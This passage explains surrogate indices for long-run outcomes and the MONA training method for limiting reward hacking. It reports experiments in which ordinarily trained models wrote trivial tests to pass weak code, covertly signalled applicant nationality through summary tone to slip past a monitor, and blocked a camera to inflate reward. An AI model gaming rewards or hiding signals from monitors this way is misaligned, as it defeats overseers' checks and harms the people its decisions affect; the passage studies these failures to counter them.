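Surrogacy can also fail even when the early measures capture every route from a change to the long-run outcome. People with a lot of free time may visit a streaming service often and also keep their subscriptions longer, which would make visits look more valuable in the old records than they are. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such hidden causes lead to overestimates. A change could even increase short-term engagement while reducing the number of customers who stay, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

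*Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that, according to practitioners in industry, some companies estimate the long-run effect on a measure simply by multiplying the short-run effect on it by a conversion factor. This method can't detect a change that helps at first and does harm later.

A company can check an index by applying it to an old experiment whose long-run result is already known. If the index predicts that result from only the first few weeks of data, that is good evidence that it will also work for similar changes. It is weaker evidence for a new kind of change, which may affect the long-run result in a different way.

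The index doesn't restrict what an agent can do, so it doesn't directly reduce performance. The main burden is collecting long-run records and keeping them up to date. It is also safer to use the index to judge one proposed change than to use it as a reward for an agent that searches through millions of them. Such a search would tend to find changes that raise the forecast without improving the outcome, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

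### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted judge

Records of outcomes are less useful if the agent can influence how people measure those outcomes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which trains an agent so that it gains nothing from setting up a trick that would raise its reward later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to the reward it brings now plus all the reward that follows. MONA leaves out what follows and puts an overseer's judgement in its place:

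score = immediate reward + approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. It resembles a shaping reward, but it comes from the overseer's foresight and must not depend on what happens next. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, as long as the overseer can see why each step is a good idea.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests. Both versions received the same rewards for each step, so the difference came from how far ahead the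 model was trained to optimise.

In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The model with ordinary training learned to signal the applicant's nationality covertly through the tone of its summaries, and the monitor did not detect it. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary was favourable, but when it described her as English, the summary emphasised how little money she had left. When the researchers changed only the nationality on applications, this model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score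 hardly changed. The MONA model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

The monitor probably did not teach the model to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still used the hidden signal. They suggest that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

The last experiment used a small grid in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. The task ends when a camera detects a box going in. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so an agent that uses one box to block the camera and then pushes both into the hole gets almost twice the reward. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this. With MONA, the agent gained nothing by blocking the camera, so it pushed in one box as intended.

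Here the researchers could also make the overseer's judgement worse. When the overseer had poor foresight, an agent trained to consider only the next step sometimes failed at the task. Letting the agent plan a little further ahead solved this without leading it to block the camera, but a designer would need to know how far ahead the agent can plan before it starts doing so.

MONA depends on an overseer who can judge individual steps well. It does nothing about a bad step that earns a high score immediately, such as a flattering answer or a program that contains the expected test results. The agent can also still earn reward by persuading the overseer that a step is better than it is.

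MONA can also reduce performance. The Go-playing program AlphaGo won a game against the champion Lee Sedol with a move that top players at first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved the move in advance, so MONA would have made it very hard to learn. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think better monitoring is enough for those. They developed it for future systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate. Their language-model experiments involved only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is much weaker than the models of 2026, so the results don't show how well MONA would work with a model that is better at persuading its overseer.

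They also disagree with proposals to judge actions by their results. In a further loan experiment, they based approval on how well a frozen copy of the model finished the task. The model soon learned to pass the nationality to the frozen copy through its tone, and the original problem returned. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer beforehand.

The hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues tested taught a chatbot not to misdescribe televisions, a kind of one-step deception that MONA can't prevent. It worked because nothing the chatbot said could change whether a television had 8K resolution. In the loan experiment, however, the model's own summary determined what the frozen copy did, so the result was not an independent check.
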